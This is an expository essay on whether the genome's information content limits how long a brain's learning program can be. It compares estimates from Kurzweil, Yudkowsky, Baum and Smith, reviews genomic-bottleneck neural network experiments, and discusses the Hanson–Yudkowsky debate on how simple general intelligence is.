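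The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the argument. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information after removing repeats such as Alu, a short sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He gave a longer calculation in a talk in August 2010, which the biologist PZ Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with 3 billion base pairs, or 800 million bytes, and said that lossless compression reduces them to 50 million bytes. He attributed about half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes to a million lines of code.

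The compression step changes Kurzweil's estimate the most, and it seems to be wrong. Lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, would have to shrink the data by 94% to reach his 50 MB. Smith puts Alu at about 11% of human DNA, so even deleting every copy would leave 89%. Wang, in *Genome Bound of Intelligence Hypothesis*, a page on a personal website, gives 580 MB for the most strongly compressed file. Getting down to 50 MB requires discarding DNA that seems to have no function. Kurzweil's figure is close to the 60 MB that selection has preserved, so it may be about right for a different reason.

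The estimate of a million lines is less secure because it assumes 25 bytes a line and compares compressed DNA with uncompressed code. If compression shrinks code to a quarter of its size, the same information would fill four million lines.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to derive from evolutionary theory a limit on how much DNA selection can maintain. Copying errors keep damaging genes, and a harmful mutation disappears only when its carriers die or fail to reproduce. A mildly harmful mutation spreads further before it kills a carrier, so removing each mutation takes about one death on average, however harmful it is. If half of each generation leaves no offspring, selection supplies one bit per generation. Mammals make about one copying error per 10^8 bases per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that selection can protect at most about 10^8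 bases, which at 2 bits each is 25 MB.

Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that the bits selection supplies are different from the bits that matter in the finished genome. If most of a program's code arises at random and a programmer may correct only K bits of it, far more than K bits could still affect how the finished program works. Yudkowsky replied that selection must keep protecting every base that matters, however it arose.

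The calculation also failed because one death can remove many mutations at once, as Yudkowsky explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Sex shuffles the mutations, so some individuals get more than others, and those with the most are most likely to die. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √N. Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the calculation, and the results didn't match. Wei Dai, who rewrote the simulation, reported that the amount of information selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate.

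If all 3 billion bases mattered, an error rate of one per 10^8 bases would give each child 30 new mutations. Selection keeps up once √N reaches 30, where N is the number of harmful mutations per genome, so the population would settle at about 900 of them, or three in every ten million bases. By this reasoning, selection could maintain up to around 10^16 bases, far more than the genome contains.

The simulation is idealised too, because it always removes the least fit half and adds up the harm from each mutation. Real selection is less efficient, so the true limit could be much lower. Watkins's *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* also derives a limit on the information that selection can put into a genome, with separate calculations for sexual and asexual reproduction. Selection may well have a limit that matters, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support a figure of 25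 MB. He withdrew the calculation, though he still thought that most human DNA is junk.

The physicist Eric Baum counted genes instead of DNA. In his announcement of *What is Thought?* (2004), he said that the compact program of the mind is in the DNA, not the brain. According to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, Baum estimated in the book that this program is about 80 million bits long, or 10 MB. Smith does a version of the calculation with newer numbers. About 23,000 genes each code for a protein of some 300 amino acids, and there are 20 kinds of amino acid. That gives 300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,297 bits per protein and 30 million bits in all, which Smith doubles to allow for the DNA that controls the genes. With 30,000 genes, a common estimate in 2004, the same calculation gives 78 million bits, close to Baum's figure.

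Baum then noticed that many different proteins can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Specifying a protein that does this job takes only log₂ 10^11 ≈ 37 bits. If every protein took 37 bits, specifying a human would take about 1.7 million bits, or 210 KB, with the same doubling. Baum's own result was over four times as large because of an arithmetic slip that Smith found. Smith admits that this extrapolates from a single protein. The reasoning is sound, since any genome that works would do, but many proteins probably do jobs that far fewer chains can do.

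Smith's own method ignores the proteins' sequences and describes only how the chemicals in a cell affect each other. The simpler of his two models has 33,000 chemicals: one protein for each of 23,000 genes, plus 10,000 others. Two other chemicals directly affect the concentration of each one. Listing these links, the strength of each effect to within about 11%, and the starting concentrations takes 2.4 million bits. The second model also includes the pieces of RNA that cells cut and join when they read a gene, about 17 per gene, and takes 32.4 million bits. Smith then takes 2% of each total, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar, which gives 6 KB and 81 KB. He expects each estimate to be right within a factor of four.

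| Estimate | Length | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Raw genome | 750 MB | Every base counts |
| Wang | 580 MB | Only file compression shortens the genome |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 MB, of which 25 MB for the brain | 94% of the genome is redundant |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | 25 MB | One death removes one mutation |
| Baum, 2004 | 10 MB | Only genes and their controls count |
| Smith, whole organism | 300 KB or 4 MB | A network of chemical effects is enough |
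| Baum, corrected by Smith | 210 KB | Every protein is as easy to find as one that binds ATP |
| Smith, human intelligence | 6 KB or 81 KB | Only 2% of the network separates us from an unintelligent animal |

The last row is an estimate of how much one would have to add to a chimpanzee to get a human, not of the length of a mind, since the chimpanzee already has eyes, memory, motives and a brain that learns. Smith's more direct count of the differences between the two genomes gives a much larger number than this estimate. If 2% of the roughly 40 million differences are in DNA that matters and each takes 10 bits, the total is 8 million bits, or 1 MB. Counting only changes on the human side halves this, and counting only changes in the coding parts of genes halves it again, to 250 KB.

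The safe upper limit on the length of the learning program for a whole brain is 750 MB, provided that R and E are small. An estimate of 10 to 60 MB seems reasonable. The lower figures depend on untested guesses about biochemistry.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil's talk led to a public argument, partly because press reports said he expected people to reverse-engineer the brain within ten years. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. Myers, who studies how embryos develop, called the premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and bits of conditional logic, not the brain's design, and that the brain emerges as hundreds of billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings.

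One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He estimates that Kurzweil's compression would leave about 12 bytes to describe it. Yet RHEB helps control how fast cells multiply by acting through a network of other proteins. Biologists discovered this by altering one protein at a time and measuring the others, and could not have deduced it from the sequence.

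Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that the genome was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He had mentioned it to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain has many repeated structures, such as a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

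In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argued that starting with little information doesn't limit a process that keeps adding more. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't measure how much information went into Microsoft Word, and a perfect emulator of the processor doesn't include the game *Halo*. Myers also denied that repeated modules make the brain simple, because neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

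Kurzweil had not proposed to work out a brain from its DNA, though Myers was right that nobody could. A limit on a program's length can hold even if nobody understands the program. RHEB's effects are hard to predict, but if they follow from its sequence and the laws of chemistry, they add nothing to the length of a simulation program that already contains both. The same is true of the interactions among billions of cells.

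Myers summed up his view as "The genome is not the program; it's the data". This distinction doesn't matter for Kolmogorov complexity, which includes the length of any data the program needs. If the process of development is the program and the genome is its data, the total length is the sum of the two.

The processor analogy is better. Word and *Halo* came from programmers, so the number of transistors doesn't limit them. If a growing brain similarly takes in a lot of design information from outside the genome, R or E is large and the bound fails. Myers didn't estimate how much that might be.

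### The cell that reads the genome

The genome may be short only because the cell that reads it supplies most of the design. This is the same problem as the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity, with the cell as the reference machine. Recent critics of the genome bound make this their main objection.

Part of the cell's contribution is easy to count. Cells read a gene in three-letter words, and each of the 64 possible words stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". The full dictionary takes 64 × log₂ 21 ≈ 281 bits. The machinery that applies it is far more complicated, but the genome contains the instructions for building it. An egg needs its first set of this machinery from the mother, and G already includes the description of the machinery's parts.

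The rest of the description is how much of each part the egg contains and where. Smith's models allow 5 bits per chemical for the starting amounts, which comes to 20 KB in the simpler model and 260 KB in the other. They leave out the layout of the egg, so the true number may be higher. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* lives and reproduces with a genome of only 1.16 million bits, or 145 KB. That genome also needs a cell to read it, but its small size suggests that a basic DNA-reading machine doesn't take many megabytes to describe.

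A program on an ordinary computer would also need the laws of chemistry, since these determine how a protein folds and what it sticks to. Folding is hard to compute, but it isn't a source of useful designs. Random DNA in the same cell gives proteins that fold in equally complicated ways and almost never do anything useful. The physical constants were the same for billions of years before there were brains, and brains changed when genomes did. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by some people, that the constants encode part of the brain's design far down in their decimal digits, though it doesn't strictly rule it out.

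Humans, mice and worms all read their DNA with very similar machinery, so the differences between their brains must come almost entirely from their genomes. The cell is therefore unlikely to hold much information specific to human brains. R still isn't zero, because a program has to include the code that every organism shares. An R of a few megabytes would barely change a limit of 750 MB, but it could easily exceed the smallest estimates in the table.

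The larger problem is running time, because a program made of a genome, an egg and the laws of chemistry would have to simulate nine months of reactions in an embryo, which no computer could do. A programmer who wants a usable AI must replace the chemistry with something faster, and the genome sets no limit on how long the replacement code could be. The genome therefore bounds only K, which ignores running time. To support his estimate of a million lines, Kurzweil would also need to show that a fast program can be about as short.

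### The womb and the world

*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurologist's blog post, objects to Kurzweil's reference to the brain before it interacts with its environment. The post argues that no such brain exists, because brains organise themselves in response to use. The visual cortex needs visual input, depth perception needs both eyes, movement needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need language. The neurologist gives Kurzweil some credit but sides mostly with Myers.

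These facts show that the brain needs input, but not that the input supplies many bits of the brain's design. Children who grow up in a desert see very different things from children who grow up in a city, and both learn to see. If almost any normal scene is enough, the design doesn't depend on the details of the scenes. A program could get its input from a camera or from a short routine that generates varied images.

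Many animals need very little input. Zador points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and that a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and when mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups dig like their biological parents. In these cases the animal must be born with the information. Humans learn for much longer, so spiders and mice are weaker evidence about human brains.

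A newer version of the objection is that the genome can use information from the world, much as a program uses a library. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, evolution could rely on every child having a concept of a bear, even with no description of bears in the DNA. People seem to be born ready to recognise snakes, for example, and quickly learn to fear a particular kind if they see adults fear it. A few bits of DNA might therefore have a very detailed effect, because the brain gets the details from outside.

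The description of a finished mind may be short given the world, but much longer without it. This difference matters less to someone building an AI, who can supply photographs, recordings and text just as parents supply pictures of bears. The learning program can be short even if it needs an enormous amount of data. Smith estimates that a person takes in about 4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes in a lifetime, more than half a million times the length of the genome.

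*Lost in translation* draws a different conclusion from the gap between the size of the genome and the number of synapses. It argues that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because the genome is too small to specify it. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the numbers alone. A short rule can specify every connection in an enormous network, so the argument also needs evidence that no such rule would produce a working brain.

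### Growing a large network from a small one

People can test whether a short description can produce a capable network by using artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Zador's 2019 paper named the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it might be useful. An animal whose genome is too small to store every detail must store general rules, and these may work better in new situations. The lungfish has a much longer genome than ours, so evolution could have given us a much longer one too.

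Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Their "p-network" performs a task, and a much smaller "g-network" represents the genome. Every unit in the p-network has a binary label, for example ten digits long. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

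The two networks train in turns. The p-network first practises its task briefly. The g-network then learns to approximate the resulting weights, and the weights it generates become the p-network's new starting point. For handwritten digit recognition, the team repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well a p-network with newly generated weights performed without any practice.

| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score without practice | Score of a fully trained network |
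|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten classes | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score about 10% on each task. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance, so the g-network had learned which connections should be strong, not just the right mix of strengths. On the video game BeamRider, 492-fold compression preserved almost all of the trained performance, and results remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold.

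In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. The team reports excellent results at only 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline at higher compression. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that slid on their backs or tumbled on their heads, but those grown from a g-network ran normally. The compressed version also adapted faster when the team raised gravity by half. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can favour more general solutions.

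Other results don't support it. Networks grown from a g-network started out performing better than ordinary ones but then learned no faster. When the g-network had been trained on handwritten digits, the networks grown from it were slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues also say that they didn't try to model development realistically. Their g-network learns directly from the trained p-network, as if children inherited what their parents had learned.

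Part of a 322-fold compression may come from removing waste, because the original networks were larger than necessary. Shuvaev and colleagues note that standard methods can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. The ratio also leaves out the code that arranges the units in layers and feeds their labels to the g-network. That code plays the role of the cell and is short in this case.

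A later paper, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), compares g-networks that output fixed weights with a version that outputs probabilities and draws the weights at random. The random version does better at high compression, particularly for larger networks.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a g-network to generate the links between copies of a module of 20 to 80 units. One task was to determine whether the number of 1s among the last N digits was odd. The network gained a module each time N increased by one. With 80 units per module and N at 40, training the links between modules directly means adjusting about 240,000 weights. The g-network had three layers of 16 units, and its size hardly changed as N grew. Networks with small modules were also more robust to random changes in the links between modules if a g-network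 had generated those links.

This task suits the method because each module does almost the same job as the one before, so one rule can describe all the links. The g-network generated only those links, while ordinary training set the connections inside the first module and the outputs. The experiments show that a short description can produce a network that works immediately, but their highest compression ratios are in the thousands, and a genome that specified every synapse in a human brain would need about 600,000.

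## Does a short program mean that the brain works by a few simple principles?

Even if the learning program for a brain is as short as the genome suggests, it could consist of thousands of unrelated parts. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 25 MB, or 200 million bits. That is enough for 10,000 separate routines of about 60 lines each, or for ten general principles and a very long list of settings. Both programs would be the same length, but an AI designer could learn far more from the one with ten principles.

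### Yudkowsky's case for a simple brain

On 29 June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They disagreed about whether the first group to build an AI smarter than people could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" could do it, if the team found a few deep insights that everyone else lacked. His case therefore depended on how many insights a mind requires, and he looked to the human brain for evidence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the official transcript.

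Yudkowsky began with the genome. He put it at 750 MB, at least 90% of it junk, with about 30,000 genes for the whole body. He concluded that the brain is "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Microsoft's Windows Vista, though the brain uses its complexity far more effectively. He also thought that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was not very complicated. It has 52 major areas on each side, which differ in their local pattern of cells.

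Yudkowsky then compared humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, and their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. He argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build complex new machinery. If a new mechanism needs ten genes and half the population carries each of them, only one person in 2^10, or about 0.1%, has all ten. Selection can therefore hardly favour the complete mechanism. Evolution has to add the parts one at a time, and each part must spread before the next one can rely on it.

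Yudkowsky also mentioned a speed limit on evolution of roughly one bit of selection per generation, though he knew of an argument for a higher limit. At 20 years per generation, our ancestors have had 250,000 generations since the split, which would allow 250,000 bits, or about 31 KB. Sex may raise the limit a lot, but even 31 KB has room for nearly 800 lines of code. So the short time since the split is evidence that evolution didn't add a huge amount of new machinery, but not that it added only a single new trick.

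This small change in the brain had an enormous effect. Yudkowsky gave the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as a baby while people tried to teach them to his mother. Kanzi learned far more than other apes but never did any science. Yudkowsky inferred that a slightly better design can be worth more than millions of years of accumulated skills. A LessWrong commenter called the human advantage "the master trick", crediting Yudkowsky with the phrase. Chimpanzees aren't adapted to mathematics and humans have had little time to adapt to it, so our ability must come mostly from a general method that works on all kinds of tasks. An AI could use the same method on much faster hardware, then improve the method itself.

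Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. He based this number on reading Pearl and an encyclopedia of cognitive science, not on the genome, and he admitted that it was one of his more intuitive claims.

### Architecture or content

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually hold most of the world's intelligence. But he thought a mind's power comes mainly from its content, meaning everything it knows and all its routines and strategies, and much less from its architecture, or general design. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, but few people would move there, because New York's strength is the huge number of people already there doing specific things. A well-designed AI that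 knew almost nothing would have the same problem.

Hanson once remarked that a human head contains millions of algorithms. If we take the number literally, the genome can't specify each one separately. A million algorithms in 25 MB would get 200 bits each, or 25 characters. Most of them would have to share parts or come from experience. Hanson's argument allows for this because it doesn't require the content to be innate. The learning program can be short, as long as a mind needs a vast amount of learned content to be powerful.

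After the debate, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave his reasons for expecting few powerful insights into architecture. Studies of innovation find that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. The biggest recent successes came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program.

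Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, an AI program whose design Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a program knows, the faster it can learn. He then built CYC, a system with a great deal of content. Hanson acknowledged that CYC didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might still have too little content, or the wrong kind. But it may equally have lacked a good learning method, so CYC is weak support for Hanson's view. His point about hardware has held up better, since later AI systems needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, even though the code that trained them was short.

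Yudkowsky replied that intelligence doesn't seem to be made of many small pieces. According to Hallquist's *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he compared the brain's major systems to the heart, since a body has one big heart and not a hundred small ones. He also mentioned the g factor, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, but called it "pretty weak evidence". Hanson suggested that a chemical resource used by the whole brain could produce the same pattern. This seems right, since poor fuel makes a car worse at accelerating, climbing and towing, however many parts its engine has. Yudkowsky himself also held that all healthy people have the same complex machinery, and if so, differences between them can't show what that machinery adds.

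### What chimpanzees lack

Hanson attributed human success to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries more precisely than other animals could, and their free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for what they learned. He thought culture brings only small benefits until a species can support it well enough, then accumulates quickly. A modest change in the brain could therefore have had a huge effect without making any individual much better at thinking.

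He added that chimpanzees play no part in our economy mainly because they, like most animals, won't take orders. This may explain why they don't do simple jobs, but not why none of them does science, since horses take orders and don't do science either. The argument from culture is much better. A person who grew up alone wouldn't become a scientist, so much of the gap between a scientist and a wild chimpanzee is due to other people's discoveries. Still, Kanzi had access to some human culture and could use only a little of it, so the brain must account for part of the gap.

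The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change to a learning program can be extremely valuable. But Hanson asked how many more such changes there are, and we can't learn that from the human brain. Perhaps language was the last big step, and all later progress has come from added content.

The change may also have been larger than it sounds. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, starts from the finding that human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference affects the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, which leaves 125 million bits. English text contains about one bit per letter, so this would equal 25 million words, or about 30 times the King James Bible.

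Nielsen thinks that a group of people could eventually understand the differences, though perhaps no single person could. His figure is about 16 times the 8 million bits we get from Smith's assumptions, because Nielsen counts every difference and most of them probably do nothing. He says the figure may be a "tremendous overestimate".

Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in those 125 million bits. Yudkowsky's argument implies the opposite. If evolution had no time to build complex machinery after humans and chimpanzees split, chimpanzees must already have nearly all of it, and human intelligence is "the last layer of icing on the cake". A short list of changes to a chimpanzee's brain is useful to an AI designer only if they already have a program that works like a chimpanzee's brain, and that program could contain any number of special mechanisms.

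Another problem, raised by a LessWrong commenter, is that the ancestors of chimpanzees may have lost complex abilities after they split from ours, so the common ancestor may have been cleverer than chimpanzees are today. The human changes would still be few, but some of what chimpanzees lack would date from before the split rather than being new in humans. The commenter was 75% confident that the common ancestor used more advanced tools than modern chimpanzees do. Another commenter replied that archaeologists should have found some of these tools by now. Without such finds, the loss is only a possibility, but Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that it didn't happen.

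### Specialised regions

Chris Hallquist, a philosophy graduate who had also studied neuroscience, wrote the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's claims about the brain. His *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012) argued that the brain has many specialised regions and that the wiring inside them is probably complicated. If so, the count of 52 areas is a poor measure of how complex the cortex is.

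Before operating on patients with epilepsy, doctors stimulate parts of the brain with electricity to find the source of the seizures. Stimulating a certain spot may produce a feeling in the left foot, and the layout of such spots is much the same from patient to patient. Hallquist took this consistency as evidence that much of the brain's structure is innate.

Brain damage can also cause surprisingly specific losses. People with damage to Broca's area struggle to produce words and sentences but seem to understand speech. One patient could say only "tan". People with damage to Wernicke's area may speak in fluent, grammatical sentences that make no sense, often without noticing. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a man who could see well but couldn't recognise objects. Shown a glove, he called it a continuous surface with five "outpouchings" and guessed that it might be a purse for coins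 of five sizes. He knew what it was only after he happened to put it on. Most people recognise a glove without effort, so it is easy to overlook the special machinery the brain needs to do it.

Neuroscientists understand a few of the specialised circuits well. In the retina, light on one small patch excites a cell, while light on the surrounding patches inhibits it. Under even lighting the two effects tend to cancel, so the cell responds mainly to contrast. A cell in the visual cortex takes input from several of these contrast detectors in a row. A line along the row activates all of them and makes the cell fire, but a line at another angle activates only one or a few. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered such line detectors in the 1950s by putting electrodes into animals' brains.

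The brain uses a different circuit to locate sounds. Certain cells fire only when signals from both ears arrive at the same moment, and the nerve fibres that lead to them vary in length. A sound from the left might reach the left ear 0.3 milliseconds before the right. The two signals then arrive together at a cell whose fibre from the left ear takes 0.3 milliseconds longer to carry a signal than its fibre from the right ear. Which cell fires therefore depends on where the sound came from.

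In 2005 a team led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported much more selective cells in the medial temporal lobe. One cell responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name. It responded to pictures of her as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The brain must have learned this response, since nobody is born knowing who Halle Berry is. Hallquist pointed out that such cells occur only in some regions, and inferred that those regions have special and fairly complicated wiring for this kind of learning. He expected the language regions to have special wiring too.

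Hallquist is right that the number of areas is a poor measure of complexity, but his examples show that a specialised circuit may need very little code. A rule such as "connect each cell to a row of contrast detectors at some angle" could specify millions of line detectors. The sound circuit needs little more than fibres of different lengths and a rule for when a cell fires. A few dozen such circuits might fit into a short program, though they wouldn't amount to one general method.

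One of Hallquist's other criticisms came from a mistake in his transcript. In his version, Yudkowsky said that the brain probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights. Hallquist objected that this doesn't follow from the brain being simple and powerful. In the official transcript, Yudkowsky said "we can't say" that it involves a thousand. Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten, which comes moments later in both versions, makes sense only with the official wording.

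Hallquist's reasoning still applies to the smaller number, because a program's length in bits doesn't measure how many ideas someone needs to understand it. A commenter on the *Partial Transcript* gave the extreme example of one megabyte with a thousand deep insights, which would be much harder to understand than a petabyte (a billion megabytes) with ten insights and an enormous list of parts.

### Is there one learning method for the whole cortex?

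Regions of the adult brain could differ because evolution gave each one its own program. Or they might all run nearly the same learning program and differ because they receive different inputs. The second explanation would also account for why the regions are in the same places in most people, since the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places.

Nielsen describes an experiment that tested this. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported rerouting the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex then developed a map of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, similar to the map usually found in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights flashing from different directions, so they seemed to see with the auditory cortex, at least crudely.

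The experiment is good evidence that two parts of the cortex share some learning principles. It doesn't show that the auditory cortex can see as well as the visual cortex, because the tests covered only very basic vision and the map was less orderly than usual. Both regions also process signals from the senses, so the experiment is only weak evidence about regions for language or planning.

Human brains provide similar evidence. A commenter on Hallquist's post objected that Hallquist had neglected recovery from brain damage in childhood, when other regions can take over the lost functions. If a region needed an innate program to do its job, other regions should be unable to do it. Another commenter mentioned a study of eight adults born without the bundle of fibres that normally connects the two halves of the brain. Scans showed that the halves were about as well synchronised as in other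 people.

The positions of the language areas may also depend on which regions are next to them. One commenter cited the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argued that Broca's area varies in location more than other regions do and lies right next to the areas that control the speech muscles. A general learning program could start to handle speech there simply because those areas are close by. The commenter knew of no test of this idea.

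The opposing view has a long history in AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, thought of the mind as a society of many simple but very different processes. He wrote of human intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick", and later cited the hundreds of structurally different brain regions as evidence. Evolutionary psychologists also point to behaviours that seem to exist in every culture, such as music, dance, swear words and the use of verbs, and conclude that many special behaviours are innate.

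Nielsen answers that different structures can follow from a common principle. Planets, comets and tides behave very differently, but Newton explained them all with one law of gravity. This shows that Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of regions, though it isn't evidence that the brain has such a law. Universal behaviours are also weak evidence for separate innate programs, because people everywhere share much of their environment as well as their genes.

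Some writers on LessWrong have gone much further than Nielsen. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. *My computational framework for the brain* compares the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, to an artificial neural network with random initial weights. On this view, the neocortex can't make correct predictions or do anything useful until it has learned from experience.

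These are hypotheses and not experimental results, and even if they are right, they don't reduce the brain to one principle. *My computational framework for the brain* excludes the structures beneath the cortex from its blank slate. Innate abilities, such as a newborn colt's ability to walk, could depend on those structures. The paper also describes the neocortex as highly structured for learning particular kinds of patterns, and this structure must be part of the learning program. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* calls the innate learning and reward machinery "somewhat complicated".

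The evidence from ferrets and from children who recover from brain damage makes it unlikely that every region of the cortex has a completely separate program. More plausibly, the cortex uses a common learning method with different settings in different regions, while other parts of the brain use older, more specialised machinery. A program for such a brain could easily be short, but a designer would need to understand more than one key principle to copy it.

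### Would a smaller Windows be a better Windows?

Hallquist questioned whether a short program must contain deep insights. He imagined Microsoft telling its programmers to write an operating system that did most of what Windows does in far less code. He expected them to reuse code wherever they could and to make each piece do as many jobs as possible. They would learn tricks that suited their own situation but wouldn't help anyone build a much more powerful operating system. The brain may be compact for similar reasons.

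Several programmers disagreed. One pointed to a project that aimed to do roughly the work of Windows, Office, a web browser and an email program in 20,000 lines of code, which would fill a 400-page book at 50 lines a page. A single graphics system drew everything from letters to windows, so letting users rotate a window to any angle took only two more lines. Adding a new programming language took one or two hundred. General methods made the code both shorter and more flexible. But the commenter admitted to ignoring speed, and a fast version might need to be much longer.

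Another reply was that compression hardly changes the comparison between the brain and Windows. Aggressive compression might shrink Vista to a third of its size, but that is a small change next to the uncertainty about the genome, where estimates range from a few hundred kilobytes to 750 MB. The commenter noted that with unlimited cleverness and running time, a much shorter program might do the same work. But evolution had limited time to design the genome, and a brain must work in real time.

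A third commenter, citing Solomonoff induction, argued that finding a much shorter version of Windows is what it means to have deep insights into operating systems. Newton's law is an insight of this kind because it replaced separate descriptions of many motions. But a shorter version doesn't always reflect insight, since someone can compress Windows into a zip file without learning how it works. The commenter's reply is a good one if the short program also handles cases that its author didn't plan for, as the graphics system did with rotated windows.

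Shortening a program can bring insight, so Hallquist's analogy fails as a general claim, but it still works as a warning about the genome. A genome can evolve without being readable, and many genes do several jobs at once, much like the recycled code in the analogy. If a brain's program is short, we would have to understand it to know whether general principles generate most of it or its parts share code in ways that work only in a brain.

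Hallquist also objected that a growing brain takes in information from outside, so a simple genome doesn't imply a simple brain. This is true of an adult brain, but, like the similar objection to the genome bound, it doesn't affect the case for a short learning program. As one commenter replied, an AI designer whose program could reach human-level intelligence by learning from a few years of video would already have done very well.

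### How intelligible is intelligence?

Salamon and colleagues had tried to weigh the evidence more systematically the year before the debate. They defined the intelligibility of intelligence as the extent to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles rather than a collection of special solutions. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, was near the simple-principles end of this range. He had said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby held the opposite view, seeing the mind as a Swiss army knife of separate tools.

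Salamon and colleagues draw some of their evidence from mathematics. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method is better than another when we average over all possible worlds. Suppose that every sequence of three binary digits is equally likely and the first two digits are 1s. The third is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a program that predicts 1 does no better than one that predicts 0. General intelligence can exist only because the real world has regularities that appear in many different tasks. They conclude that we can understand intelligence only to the extent that we can understand the world.

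They also consider how animals became intelligent. If intelligence depended on many special tricks, adding more of the same brain tissue shouldn't help much. They compare such a collection of tricks to a phone book, where no simple edit turns the first half into the second. But larger brains are associated with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This supports the idea that the brain has a design that improves as it grows. However, a brain with a hundred specialised regions might also improve if they all became larger, so the evidence doesn't distinguish well between one method and many.

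Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Their common ancestor resembled a flatworm, so evolution seems to have found complex learning fairly easily once animals had nervous systems. We would observe intelligent life on Earth however unlikely it was, since otherwise we wouldn't be here. This objection may apply to the first nervous systems, as Salamon and colleagues note, but it doesn't explain the crows and octopuses, because we could exist without them. However, a trait that evolves easily isn't necessarily simple. Eyes also evolved many times, and they have many specialised parts.

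Other evidence was mixed. People are excellent at ancestral tasks such as seeing and finding their way, but poor at long mental arithmetic. They seem to handle new problems partly by adapting old abilities, for example by picturing an abstract idea. This suggests that enough special abilities can add up to something like general intelligence. Human culture advanced through both general ideas, such as the scientific method, and particular ones, such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. AI has also had general advances, such as Bayesian networks, and special tricks, such as PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

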